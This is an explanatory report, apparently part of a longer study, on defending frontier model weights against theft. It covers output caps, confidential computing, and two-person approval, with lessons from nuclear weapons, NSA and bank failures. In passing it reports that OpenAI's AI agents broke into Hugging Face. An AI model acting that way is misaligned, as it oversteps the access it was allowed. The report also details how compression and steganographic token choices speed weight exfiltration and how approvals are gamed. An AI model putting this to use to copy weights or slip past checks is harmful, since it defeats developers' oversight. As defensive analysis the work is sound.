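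Brown and colleagues tested how much a thief could compress a model's weights. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained the restored copy on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by only 1.6 percent. A model with random weights did no better than chance after the same training, so the compressed file must have preserved the original model's knowledge.

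The paper estimates that weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times, though the evidence is weaker toward the top of that range. The researchers measured how closely compressed weights matched the originals for a model with 70 billion parameters, and inferred that 160-fold compression might be possible. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, but the researchers' results suggest that larger models are easier to compress.

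Compressed 16-fold, the 1 TB model is 62.5 GB. Under RAND's monthly quota per account, copying it out would take a little over five years with one account, or about five and a half weeks with 50. Compressed 100-fold, the model is 10 GB, which would take ten months with one account or six days with 50. At that compression, a total cap of 1 percent of the full file would still allow someone to copy out the entire model within a year.

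The shorter time also gives the security team less time to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that takes *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 22 percent for a five-month theft and 94 percent for a six-day theft. Their scenario involves an outsider who has broken into a server, but the same arithmetic applies to an employee.

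A developer could respond by lowering the cap. To let no more than 1 percent of a 10 GB file out in a year, it would have to limit researchers' combined output to 100 MB a year. Split among 50 researchers, that is about 5.5 KB each per day, or roughly 900 words. Whether an output cap leaves researchers enough room to work therefore depends on how much frontier models can be compressed. RAND also notes that output caps may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

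### Which research fits through the interface?

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not significantly restrict legitimate work. Others said the limits are ineffective and would severely harm that work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of output in mind.

400 KB of plain text is about 67,000 words, far more than a researcher can read in an hour. Someone who wants a test score, a table or a short log file would hardly notice the limit. But interpretability researchers often study activations, the intermediate numbers that a model produces as it processes each token. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 16-bit numbers per token, one token yields 2 MB of activations, which would take five hours to leave the server. The monthly quota of 1 GB would cover 500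 tokens, or roughly 375 words.

Such a researcher has to run the analysis on the server and bring out only the results, which is possible when they know in advance what to look for. Exploratory work is harder, because people often find out what matters by looking through the raw data. They could do this inside the isolated room, but RAND acknowledges that the room costs more and is difficult to scale. A capped server also needs tools that warn people before they use up their quota by accident, for example by leaving a program printing its progress overnight.

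When a program crashes, an engineer usually debugs it by inspecting the computer's memory, which in this case contains the weights. Reviewed functions are nearly useless for this because the fault may be in one of them. With a capped server, the engineer can run the debugger on the server and read short extracts of memory, but can no longer download the full contents after a crash.

Reviewed functions don't support new architectures either. The forward pass that the security team certified is written for a particular structure, so a researcher who wants to change the structure has to write new code that handles the weights. They can often start with a small model whose weights need little protection, but to check that the idea works at full size, they need either a capped server or a review of the new code.

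RAND's benchmark therefore divides people more by task than by seniority. Inference and routine fine-tuning can be done through reviewed functions, and most open-ended research could move to a capped server if researchers changed their tools. Much popular research software needs full access to the weights, so the developer would have to pay for new tools before it could take those researchers off the access list. No developer has published a measurement of how much research time these researchers would lose.

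### Output limits in use

The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict how fast data can leave the secure environments where the weights are stored. AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's own tier of safeguards and is different from RAND's SL3. Anthropic described most of its measures as established practice but called the bandwidth controls more unusual and experimental.

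The controls had already forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. In May 2025, the limits were not yet low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed, but Anthropic expected them to reach that level "over time", even against an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems significantly. The company published no rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculations above for its models. It also relied partly on security systems that detected unusual bandwidth use and blocked suspicious traffic. If the detection works, it can protect weights at a higher transfer rate than a fixed annual cap would allow.

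A cap is much harder to apply to the servers that answer customers. At SL4, RAND extends the limit to every connection and enforces it in hardware, for example with cables of limited bandwidth. RAND gives the example of a limit of 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 50 GB for a 1 TB model. But inference providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centers, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, their paper, gives an example with about 1 TB of outgoing traffic a day, which would use up the 50 GB annual allowance in a little over an hour. According to a reply in the discussion of Greenblatt's proposal, his method requires total output to be comparable in scale to the weights, which the reply describes as reasonably likely for a developer's most capable model. At 1 TB a day,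 a 1 TB model would meet that condition only for about a day at a time.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking the content of the traffic instead. An attacker who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in its answers by choosing slightly different words. To catch this, a separate, isolated server recalculates the answers with the same random starting value and flags tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to choose. Small differences between machines still allow some data to be hidden, but in tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method limited this to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. For the 1 TB model, they estimate that stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

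That would let a developer put less trust in the engineers who maintain its inference servers. But if a thief first compressed the file 16-fold, the 200 days would fall to less than two weeks.

### Trusting a chip instead of an administrator

None of these interfaces stops an administrator with access to the decrypted weights on a running server from copying them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected area on the chip. RAND requires that this area withstand physical attacks and that even the approved code inside it be unable to output the weights or the key. An administrator could then restart the machine or replace a part without being able to read the model.

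In a March 2026 draft, nearly two years after RAND's experts judged the technique unready, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the isolation of memory and the checks on code depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so the AI chip cannot enforce them alone. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Thiergart and colleagues mention a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that verifies the sequence of tasks as well as each task and doesn't require a developer to trust the main processor. But they warn that hardware features take years to develop, so developers have to press chip suppliers for them early.

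Another proposal, *CloakLM* (2026), tries to make theft harder on existing chips. It keeps changing where parts of the model sit in memory and disguises how data moves between chips, so that someone who captures the data has trouble reconstructing the model. *CloakLM* reports that this makes reconstruction substantially harder without a loss of performance. The method may be useful on rented machines, but it only hinders thieves, whereas confidential computing is supposed to deny them readable weights altogether.

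The SL5 draft combines both kinds of restriction. It places work that needs the weights (training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability) in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated systems that run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if everything else fails. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft is a plan for 2028 or 2029, and it does not report that any developer has built such an enclave.

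Even a flawless enclave would depend on the people who can sign its code. If a chip runs any code with a valid signature, an employee who can sign code alone can approve a program that sends the weights out slowly enough to stay within the bandwidth limit. The developer does not have to trust hundreds of researchers and administrators as much as before, but it has to ensure that no single reviewer can approve and sign a change.

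## What do two-person rules in nuclear weapons, intelligence and banking show?

The US armed forces require two people to be present around a nuclear weapon, the National Security Agency (NSA) introduced two-person access after Edward Snowden's leak, and banks divide the work of making large payments among several employees. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) drew on such precedents when it called two-party control necessary for advanced AI systems, citing vaults that open only for two people with two keys. These institutions are worth studying mainly because their rules have failed and investigators have described how.

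### Two people around a warhead

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a US nuclear weapon in military custody. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized step in the task at hand. A guard who watches a technician replace a part but cannot tell the right part from the wrong one does not count as the second person. The armed services may impose stricter limits but cannot change the rule on their own, and any exception needs a specific, formally approved safety rule.

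The Air Force's version, the Two-Person Concept, is meant to prevent both incorrect acts and unauthorized procedures by anyone acting alone, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. It covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage, which is why it requires competence. A colleague has to understand the work to catch a mistake, while being present and honest may be enough to deter a thief.

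The military combines the two-person rule with other controls. Anyone who handles a nuclear weapon or controls access to one must pass the kind of reliability screening that RAND uses as its model at SL4. Each operation must involve as few people as the work allows. Warheads usually contain permissive action links, which are locks that keep the arming circuits disabled until someone enters the right code. For some systems, the services also keep critical components in separate secure storage until an order to use the weapon arrives.

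Locks and separate storage matter because two people can conspire. Two technicians who agreed to arm a bomb would satisfy the two-person rule, but they would still need a code that somebody else holds. The Department of Defense describes its measures as layers that reduce single points of failure, and does not claim that they give absolute assurance. It sets numerical limits for the hardware. Before launch, for example, the chance that faulty components set off a warhead in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime. The department gives no such figure for the two-person rule, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one.

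Launching a Minuteman, the US land-based intercontinental missile, relies on equipment as well as people. After a valid order arrives, the missile needs specific coded inputs and the crew must turn two keys before it can launch. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed. An officer working alone therefore could not bypass this requirement as they could a checklist.

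The two-person rule applies to the people who handle and fire nuclear weapons, but not to the decision to use them, because a Department of Defense instruction makes the President the sole authority for that. RAND's SL5 is stricter in this respect because nobody, however senior, may interact with the weights alone. In an emergency, crews may depart from the nuclear rules, but they still may not use a weapon or hand it over to allied forces without a valid order. The Air Force does not count war exercises as emergencies.

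### Four checks before takeoff

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and nobody involved knew they were there. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the bases after removing their warheads. Each bomber carried 12 missiles on two racks of six.

According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the mix-up began when staff at Minot decided to replace one of the two pylons scheduled for shipment with another that had some parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan, but the documents crews used for their daily work still listed the original pylon, which still carried its warheads.

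Four groups should have caught the error before takeoff. The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, had to establish what every missile in it contained. The convoy crew had to check the payload before towing the pylons away. The crew chief then had to check it at the aircraft, and the aircrew had to check it last. None of them checked properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the officer responsible for the last check inspected only one pylon, the one without warheads. The weapons then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours until a convoy crew there followed the procedure and found them.

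The Defense Science Board found the procedures had eroded over years. The breakout crew's check should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other activity in the building until it was complete. To save time, crews had started connecting the trailer during the check. Minot had once marked harmless missiles with placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. Some crew members did not think "verify" meant a physical check.

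The weapons that left Minot by mistake were bomber weapons, for which the Air Force had also stopped requiring signatures and serial numbers at each handover between crews. It kept this requirement for missile warheads because they regularly left the base, whereas bomber weapons were supposed to stay there.

Inspectors should have noticed these changes, but some inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the study, told the Senate that the inspections' scope was "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

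The flight from Minot is evidence that people stop checking when they expect to find nothing. The Defense Science Board thought the crews might have skipped the checks because they believed the missiles were harmless, although the same checklist applied to every payload. Each crew after the first also had reason to assume that someone had already looked. The flight is only weak evidence against having two people present, because plenty of people were there at every stage.

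### The NSA after Snowden

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems. In June 2013 the NSA began a campaign called Secure the Net, which eventually included 40 security measures. Two years later, the agency told congressional committees that it had completed 34 of them.

Congress ordered the audit reported in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors visited four sites and examined seven measures that they thought addressed higher risks. They found that the NSA had carried out two effectively and two partially. The three that had failed were meant to monitor privileged users, reduce their number, and reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable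 media.

emptywheel's *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (2016), a blog post, described one of the changes after Snowden as a requirement for two parties to be present during technical work on raw data. The measures in the audit were narrower than a general two-person rule for system administrators. The NSA required two-person access to data centers and machine rooms, where the servers are. For system administration itself, the audited measure was two-stage authentication, in which one user proves their identity in two steps.

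A second person in a machine room can see a colleague plug a storage device into a server, but cannot see what an administrator does from a desk in another building. Two-stage authentication makes it harder for an outsider to use the administrator's account, but a dishonest administrator can complete both stages alone. The measures inspired by Snowden's leak therefore did not necessarily require a second person to approve what someone in his position did on the network.

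The NSA carried out both measures only in part. Staff followed consistent processes for authorizing access to the machine rooms, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three of the four sites. The agency had no guidance on managing the keys. It also had not extended two-stage authentication to all high-risk users, and officials admitted they had not used a formal process to choose which administrators in one group would get it first.

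The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users went worse. Before the campaign, the agency did not know how many it had. Officials said they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. Between July and September 2013, they revoked a large group's privileged access and made its members reapply. This gave the agency a baseline, but it reported the baseline as a reduction. The published report blacks out the numbers but describes a continued and consistent increase in privileged users once people began to re-enroll.

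The same happened with data transfer agents, the staff authorized to use removable media. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the agency asked everyone who wanted the permission to apply, compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it could not support, and declared the measure complete. The number of agents rose steadily over the next 12 months.

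The NSA's managers called their progress "a good news story" and argued that the urgency after the leak had left no time for careful planning. They pointed out that no single measure can remove all risk. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the agency had been working in a fast-moving situation but still criticized it for having no strategy for carrying out the measures or judging whether they were complete. The audit does not show whether the changes prevented another leak, but the agency did at least end up with a system of access tiers and an initial count.

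An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with its weights. If it removes everyone's access and lets people reapply, the number of approvals is its first reliable count of people with access. It can claim to have reduced access only if a later count is lower.

### Two keys and two logins

Dual control takes two main forms in banks. For a vault, two employees each hold a key and neither can open the door alone. For payments, one employee enters the instruction and another confirms it. Firstpost (2018) describes a three-role version for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions: a maker writes the message, a checker reviews it and an authorizer releases it.

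A vault lock needs two physical keys, but payment software usually identifies people by their logins, so it can separate the roles only if each person uses their own login.

Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned lenders, disclosed in early 2018 that staff at its Brady House branch in Mumbai had issued fraudulent letters of undertaking. In such a letter, the bank guarantees a customer's debt so that a bank abroad will lend to the customer. The customers were companies linked to the jeweler Nirav Modi and his uncle, and the fraud totaled about $2 billion.

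According to court documents reported on by Astro Awani, Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager, used passwords that let him both send and review SWIFT messages. In at least some cases, a more junior official could do both too. The Tribune reports that Shetty told investigators he had illegally obtained a high-level password and shared it with employees and directors of Modi's company. If so, the borrower may have been able to authorize guarantees for its own loans. The International Chamber of Commerce reports that Shetty has admitted issuing the letters but denies profiting from them.

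The letters should have stood out. Banks normally demand a cash deposit, usually for the full amount, and Indian rules limited this kind of credit for gem imports to 90 days. ISAS's *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (2018) reports that the branch demanded no deposit and kept renewing the credit for seven years. In 2017, the branch issued 151 letters, or about three a week.

According to NDTV's *PNB Internal Report Reveals Lapses That Led To $2 Billion Fraud*, Shetty avoided detection because he did not enter the letters in the bank's internal accounting software, which was not connected to its SWIFT system. Auditors were supposed to check all SWIFT transactions daily, but a former senior official at India's central bank told Onmanorama (2018) that such an auditor sometimes "just blindly signs whatever is given to him".

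In 2012 an internal memo warned that staff had not dealt with almost half the points in the branch's annual inspection report. Zee Business' *PNB fraud* adds that about 18 points were outstanding in 2016, and that Shetty was one of ten officers who signed the memo about them. The bank's policy also required regular staff transfers, but it left Shetty in place for seven years, according to BloombergQuint's *Punjab National Bank’s Internal Probe On Nirav Modi Scam Names 54 Officers*.

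Shared passwords let one person carry out both steps of a two-person control. Individual passwords might not have prevented the fraud, though, because the bank alleged that two officials took part. If the maker and the checker are both dishonest, they can follow the procedure exactly and still commit fraud. Catching them requires a check that neither controls, such as an accounting system that receives every SWIFT message automatically, or a successor who takes over the job and asks about the old letters. The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case* reports that after the fraud, the bank allowed only officers to initiate SWIFT messages. Requiring a more senior initiator does not in itself make the checker more independent.

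### A payment that passed three reviewers

In August 2020, Citibank made an honest mistake while handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders only the interest due, but sent them about $900 million, including the entire principal.

One person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields in the software. They filled in one, and all three believed that this was enough. Each reviewer could check that the screen matched what they expected, but none of the three understood what the software would do.

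Some lenders returned about $385 million when Citibank asked, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others kept more than $500 million. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports that those who kept the money argued they had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would make such an error. A trial judge sided with them in February 2021. The bank's reputation for careful controls had made its mistake look deliberate. Colleagues inside an organization can likewise take an approval as a sign that an action is deliberate, and become less likely to question it.

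In September 2022 an appeals court ruled for Citibank, partly because the loan was not due for another three years. The bank settled with the remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). Resolving the mistake took 28 months, even though everyone could trace it.

### How far the comparison goes

A warhead is a single object, so the next count will show if one has been stolen. Someone who copies a weight file leaves the original in place, so counting files would not reveal the theft. The nine hours at Barksdale were a serious lapse, but the crew found all six weapons and the Air Force could take them back. A developer that noticed a copied model nine hours late could not reverse the loss this way.

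Payments fall between the two. Money can move as quickly as data, but banks usually know where they sent it, and courts can sometimes order its return.

Banks can tolerate some failures of approval because reconciliation, audits and lawsuits give them later chances to recover the money. For weights, a second person has to catch the problem beforehand, unless something else slows the theft. Output limits can slow copying, and RAND's proposed 24-hour delay can slow changes to interface code. A developer that has two approvers but also a fast, unmonitored connection has adopted only the weakest part of the nuclear system, because the security of the weights depends on the approvers being right the first time.

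The comparison is also harder because researchers use weights all day, while operations with nuclear weapons are infrequent enough for a crew to spend 45 minutes on one check. Suppose 200 researchers each start ten jobs a day that use the weights, and every job needs approval. At 45 minutes each, the 2,000 requests would take 1,500 hours, a full working day for almost 190 people. At 30 seconds each, two people could just about handle them, but would barely have time to read the requests.

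In some ways, weights are easier to protect than warheads or money. Software can block an action until a second person approves it, record each access automatically and keep that record out of reach of the people involved. The two people do not have to be in the same place. The Air Force had to install keys on opposite sides of a room to stop one person from acting alone, and at Minot it had only checklists.

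The historical record cannot show how often two-person rules succeed. When a second person stops a theft or corrects a mistake, there may be no public report, while a failure on the scale of Minot or Punjab National Bank leads to an investigation. In the nuclear case, the effect of the second person is also impossible to separate from that of the locks, guards and screening.

### When a second person helps

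A rule can easily require competent reviewers, but finding them is hard. The nuclear rule demands that both people understand the task, and Citibank's error shows what can happen when reviewers do not. Someone who approves new code for a permitted interface would have to notice, for example, that a harmless-looking loss function could reveal the weights one at a time. Few people at a developer can do that. Those who know the code best probably work on the same team as its author, so the most competent reviewer may also be the least independent.

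Independence among reviewers matters for mistakes as well as conspiracies. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if 5 percent of errors come from a misunderstanding that all three share, about 5.1 percent get through. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same training would lower this only to 5.01 percent. A reviewer who uses a different method, such as testing what the code sends out instead of reading it, would probably help more.

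The US military also separates people by what they know. A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from the two-person teams that can give access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is an Energy Department category for information about how someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authorization. By the same logic, an engineer who knows the flaws in a developer's output limits should not also be allowed to run their own code behind those limits. This may be hard for a small company, where the engineer who built the system is often the one who has to repair it.

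Two-person approval won't work well if reviewers see hundreds of harmless requests for every one that deserves thought. How often they must review requests depends partly on how an organization arranges its work. At Minot, live weapons shared a building with harmless missiles that looked the same from the outside, and moving the harmless ones had become routine. The Defense Science Board recommended storing them separately. A developer can likewise keep work on small, low-risk models away from the systems that hold its frontier weights, and use permitted interfaces for everyday research. It can then require a second person only for unusual acts, such as copying a full set of weights or changing who has access.

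**Enforcement by mechanism** means the system stops one person from acting alone, as the missile keys do, even when everyone would prefer to skip the check. At Punjab National Bank, the software only checked that someone had entered a password for each role, so one person with both passwords could pass as two people. The physical security keys that RAND recommends at SL2 and above would be harder to share because only one person can hold a key at a time, although an employee could still lend theirs to a colleague. A mechanism also has to cover every route to what it protects. The NSA required two people at the machine-room door but left the racks inside unlocked.

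Someone from outside the chain also has to test whether the check still works. Nuclear units face inspections at least every 24 months, yet the inspectors missed years of shortcuts before the Minot flight. According to The Wire, India's central bank found that Punjab National Bank's auditors had missed the control gaps at sensitive branches and had not mentioned that staff were staying in the same jobs. The NSA audit revealed more because the Department of Defense Inspector General's auditors went to the machine rooms and tried to open the server racks themselves instead of relying on the agency's progress reports.

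## How does approval by a second person work for model weights?

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic wants to find out why a newly saved version of a model won't load, and needs access to its weights. Under the system that Anthropic described in May 2025, the request goes through four steps:

1. The engineer logs in with a physical security key. Someone who has only stolen the engineer's password gets no further.
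2. The engineer gives a justification, such as the fault they are investigating.
3. A second party authorizes the request when the engineer makes it. An approval left over from last month doesn't count.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

Software enforces the sequence, so the engineer can't skip the third step even when no colleague is available. Anthropic uses this control mainly because it makes an attacker who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. It also makes monitoring easier. When nobody has access by default, security staff have less to watch and can treat any contact with the weights that doesn't match an approved request as suspicious.

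Anthropic did not publish who may act as the second party, what that person sees before deciding, or how often they refuse. It also listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls as something it still had to reduce, but did not say whether any of these affected two-party control.

### From every system to the weights

Anthropic's July 2023 plan was broader and called for two-party control of all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical production systems. Anyone who needed to use them would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The company noted that major technology firms already worked this way and argued that small AI developers could too.

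The 2025 account describes two-party control only for access to the weights, with separate rules for code. It doesn't say whether Anthropic extended the control to every system named in 2023. This matters because someone who controls a server that builds software or stores encryption keys may be able to reach the weights even if the server holds none.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes a similar system. An internal service called AccessManager sends each request to the approvers that a policy specifies for that resource. Storage that contains weights in the research environment requires multi-party approval, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. OpenAI does not say how many people must agree, or whether the requester counts as one of the parties.

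Employees sometimes request too much access because they can't find a narrower permission. A researcher who needs one evaluation log might request a role that opens the whole storage account. An approver could easily miss this, since the broader role would also let the researcher do the job. To address this in AccessManager, OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest specific roles when someone searched for a resource. The requester checks the suggestion, and approvers check it again if the policy requires approval.

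Newer accounts add little about how this approval works. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights alongside encryption, multi-factor authentication and detailed logging, but does not mention AccessManager. In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had reduced standing privileges in its research environment. The announcement does not discuss second-person approval.

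OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* refers to protecting weights across several cloud environments, whereas the 2024 post described only Microsoft's Azure. If weights are stored in several clouds, the same approval rule has to apply in each. Otherwise, an engineer whose request is refused in one could try to access a copy of the weights in another.

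### Who may approve?

A developer can ask a peer, the owner of the data or the security team to approve requests. A peer usually knows whether the work requires the weights, but may be a friend of the requester or want the same project to succeed. The owner, perhaps the head of the team that trained the model, knows who should be using it but can quickly become a bottleneck. Security staff are more independent, but may not know whether an engineer could fix a fault without opening the weights file.

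Barrett, Joyner and colleagues discuss the same trade-off in reviewing actions afterward in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter about Google's practice. Google usually has teams review their own emergency access, because a teammate can recognize even a well-disguised action that the job didn't require. It tends to centralize the search for outside intruders, because an attacker who moves from team to team may leave only a couple of odd actions in each, and no single team would see the pattern. A developer could split approval the same way, with a peer judging whether the engineer needs access and the security team checking what else that account has requested.

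*Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes how one tool for Google Cloud finds an approver. When an employee, Alice, asks for a role, the tool shows her a list of others who are eligible for the same role on the same resource, and she chooses Bob. The tool then creates a signed token, a small piece of data that names Alice, Bob, the role, the resource and her justification. The token expires after some hours.

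The tool's method makes it likely that Bob understands the request, but letting Alice choose him is risky. Suppose one approver in 20 will agree to anything. A pool of ten has a 40 percent chance of including such a person, and a dishonest employee who knows the team will pick them. If the system assigns an approver at random, the chance of getting someone who will agree to anything is 5 percent. The system must also stop the employee from canceling and resubmitting the request until it reaches such an approver.

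### How many approvals?

NIST's dual authorization control, AC-3(2), requires at least two authorized individuals to approve an action but lets each organization choose which actions need this approval. A related NIST requirement for sensitive but unclassified government information, reproduced in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*, covers "critical or sensitive" operations. Under either one, a developer has to decide whether starting a routine fine-tuning job is sensitive enough to need a second person's approval.

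These rules usually take the form "*m* of *n*", where *n* people may approve and *m* of them must. A higher *m* makes abuse harder but also slows honest work. If each approver has a 50 percent chance of being free to answer within ten minutes, a request that needs one of five approvers has a 97 percent chance of being answered in that time. If it needs two of the five, the chance falls to 81 percent. Enlarging the pool to ten raises it to 99 percent, but also gives an attacker ten people to try to deceive or recruit.

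A developer can require different numbers of approvers for different actions. One may be enough for opening a single saved version of a model for debugging, while making a full copy could need several, as RAND's SL3 benchmark requires. NIST says organizations should consider the danger of waiting for a second person when an immediate response is needed for safety.

### What does the approval cover?

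Approval can cover a session, a single command or a specific version of a program.

| Approval covers | What the approver can check | What the requester can do afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A role or session, for example for two hours | Who wants access and why | Anything the role allows |
| One command | The exact action | Only that action |
| One version of a program | The code itself | Run that version, perhaps many times |

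Barrett and colleagues report that organizations often approve access broadly, for example by letting someone join a group with production access. Broad access helps with unusual problems for which nobody has built a tool. But an approver can be much more confident about what a narrow action will do, such as copying saved version 40 from one cluster to another. Someone given two hours of administrator access could copy every version to an outside server.

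An engineer trying to fix a model that won't load can't list every command in advance, because each result determines what to try next. Barrett and colleagues suggest a proxy, a heavily monitored machine that all the engineer's commands must pass through. The proxy can hold back a command until a peer approves it, limit which machines the engineer can reach, and keep fuller logs. A developer could let harmless commands through automatically and require approval only for commands that would read or move weights.

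### Policy software or split keys?

OpenAI and Anthropic describe software that checks whether the right people have agreed and then grants access. Google puts such checks in a shared library. One change to the library can make multi-party authorization available to every service, and a change to a configuration file can switch it on for particular actions. This makes the rule easy to apply consistently, but someone who can edit the configuration file without another person's approval can also switch it off.

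A developer could instead encrypt the weights and split the key so that no one person holds all of it. The standard technique is called secret sharing. In a simple example, the key is 7. A program draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. It gives Alice the point at step 1 (height 10), Bob the point at step 2 (height 13), and Carol the point at step 3 (height 16). Any two of them can use their points to draw the line and follow it back to 7. Alice alone can't, because a line from any starting height could pass through her point. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one person's point reveals nothing about the key. To require three people, they use a curve that takes three points to determine.

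If the key that decrypts the weights is split into shares held by different people, an administrator can't waive the approval requirement by editing a setting, because the complete key doesn't exist until enough people combine their shares. But the shares aren't tied to a particular request, so they can't limit access to two hours or one command. Once someone has assembled the key, they could keep it unless the shares are combined inside protected hardware. When someone who holds a share leaves, the company should replace the key and encrypt the weights again, or the old share will remain useful.

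Split keys therefore suit rare events better than daily research. A developer could use them for the master account that controls the approval system, or for a backup copy of the weights that staff open once a year. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions splitting keys when describing its controls. OpenAI stores secrets in key management services and limits access by role, which is a form of policy software.

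### How approval fails

Reviewers may start **approving requests out of habit**, much as crews at Minot stopped checking properly. To reduce this risk, a developer can cut the number of requests and occasionally send a fake one that a careful reviewer should refuse. It can also audit all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. If auditors check one approval in ten, someone who wrongly approves 20 requests has an 88 percent chance of having at least one of them checked. A single wrong approval has only a 10 percent chance of being checked, yet it is enough to copy a model. A developer should therefore check every approval for a full copy, preferably before copying starts.

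Some reviewers approve a request because refusing would be awkward. Barrett and colleagues give the examples of requests from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing over the reviewer's desk. They advise organizations to "make sure the technology and social dynamics allow someone to say no", and to let reviewers refer an approval to a security or investigations team afterward. A system could also hide which approver refused, though in a very small team the requester might guess who it was.

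Two engineers who approve each other's requests all week may come to treat approval as a courtesy, without meaning any harm. Assigning approvers at random breaks up such pairs, and software can look for people who approve each other unusually often. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. In a group of five, though, each person's turn comes around often, so an insider can wait for the colleague they want. Rotation works better if the developer also requires approval from someone on another team for the most dangerous actions.

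A requester can deceive even a conscientious approver, for example by describing a command as a backup when it sends the file elsewhere. The system should therefore generate the description itself from the command that will run, including the source, the destination and the amount of data. Software can also check parts of the justification. Google links sensitive access to a bug, ticket or customer case and checks whether the data match it. A similar check for model weights should deny access to saved version 41 if the ticket is about version 40.

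Deception is harder to prevent if the attacker controls the computers. Malware on an engineer's laptop could submit a request the engineer never made, and malware on the approver's laptop could approve it. Barrett and colleagues warn that employees often use nearly identical, centrally managed machines, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into many. For very risky operations, Google asks the requester to confirm on a separate, hardened phone, which it calls three-factor authorization. A dedicated service shows the request on the phone, and the production system waits for the phone's cryptographically signed approval. This doesn't stop a dishonest requester, who will confirm the request, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with approval by a second person.

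Even a perfect review can't protect the weights if someone can change the code after approval. A researcher could get a harmless program approved, then add a line that writes the weights to disk. To prevent this, the system can attach the approval to a cryptographic hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and refuse to run anything with a different hash. The hash must also cover settings and outside software libraries, because changing them can change what the program does.

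Anthropic requires cryptographically signed commits in code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. A commit is a recorded change to the code, and the signature ties it to the holder of a key. Signing makes it much harder to submit a change under a colleague's name, but someone still has to read the change.

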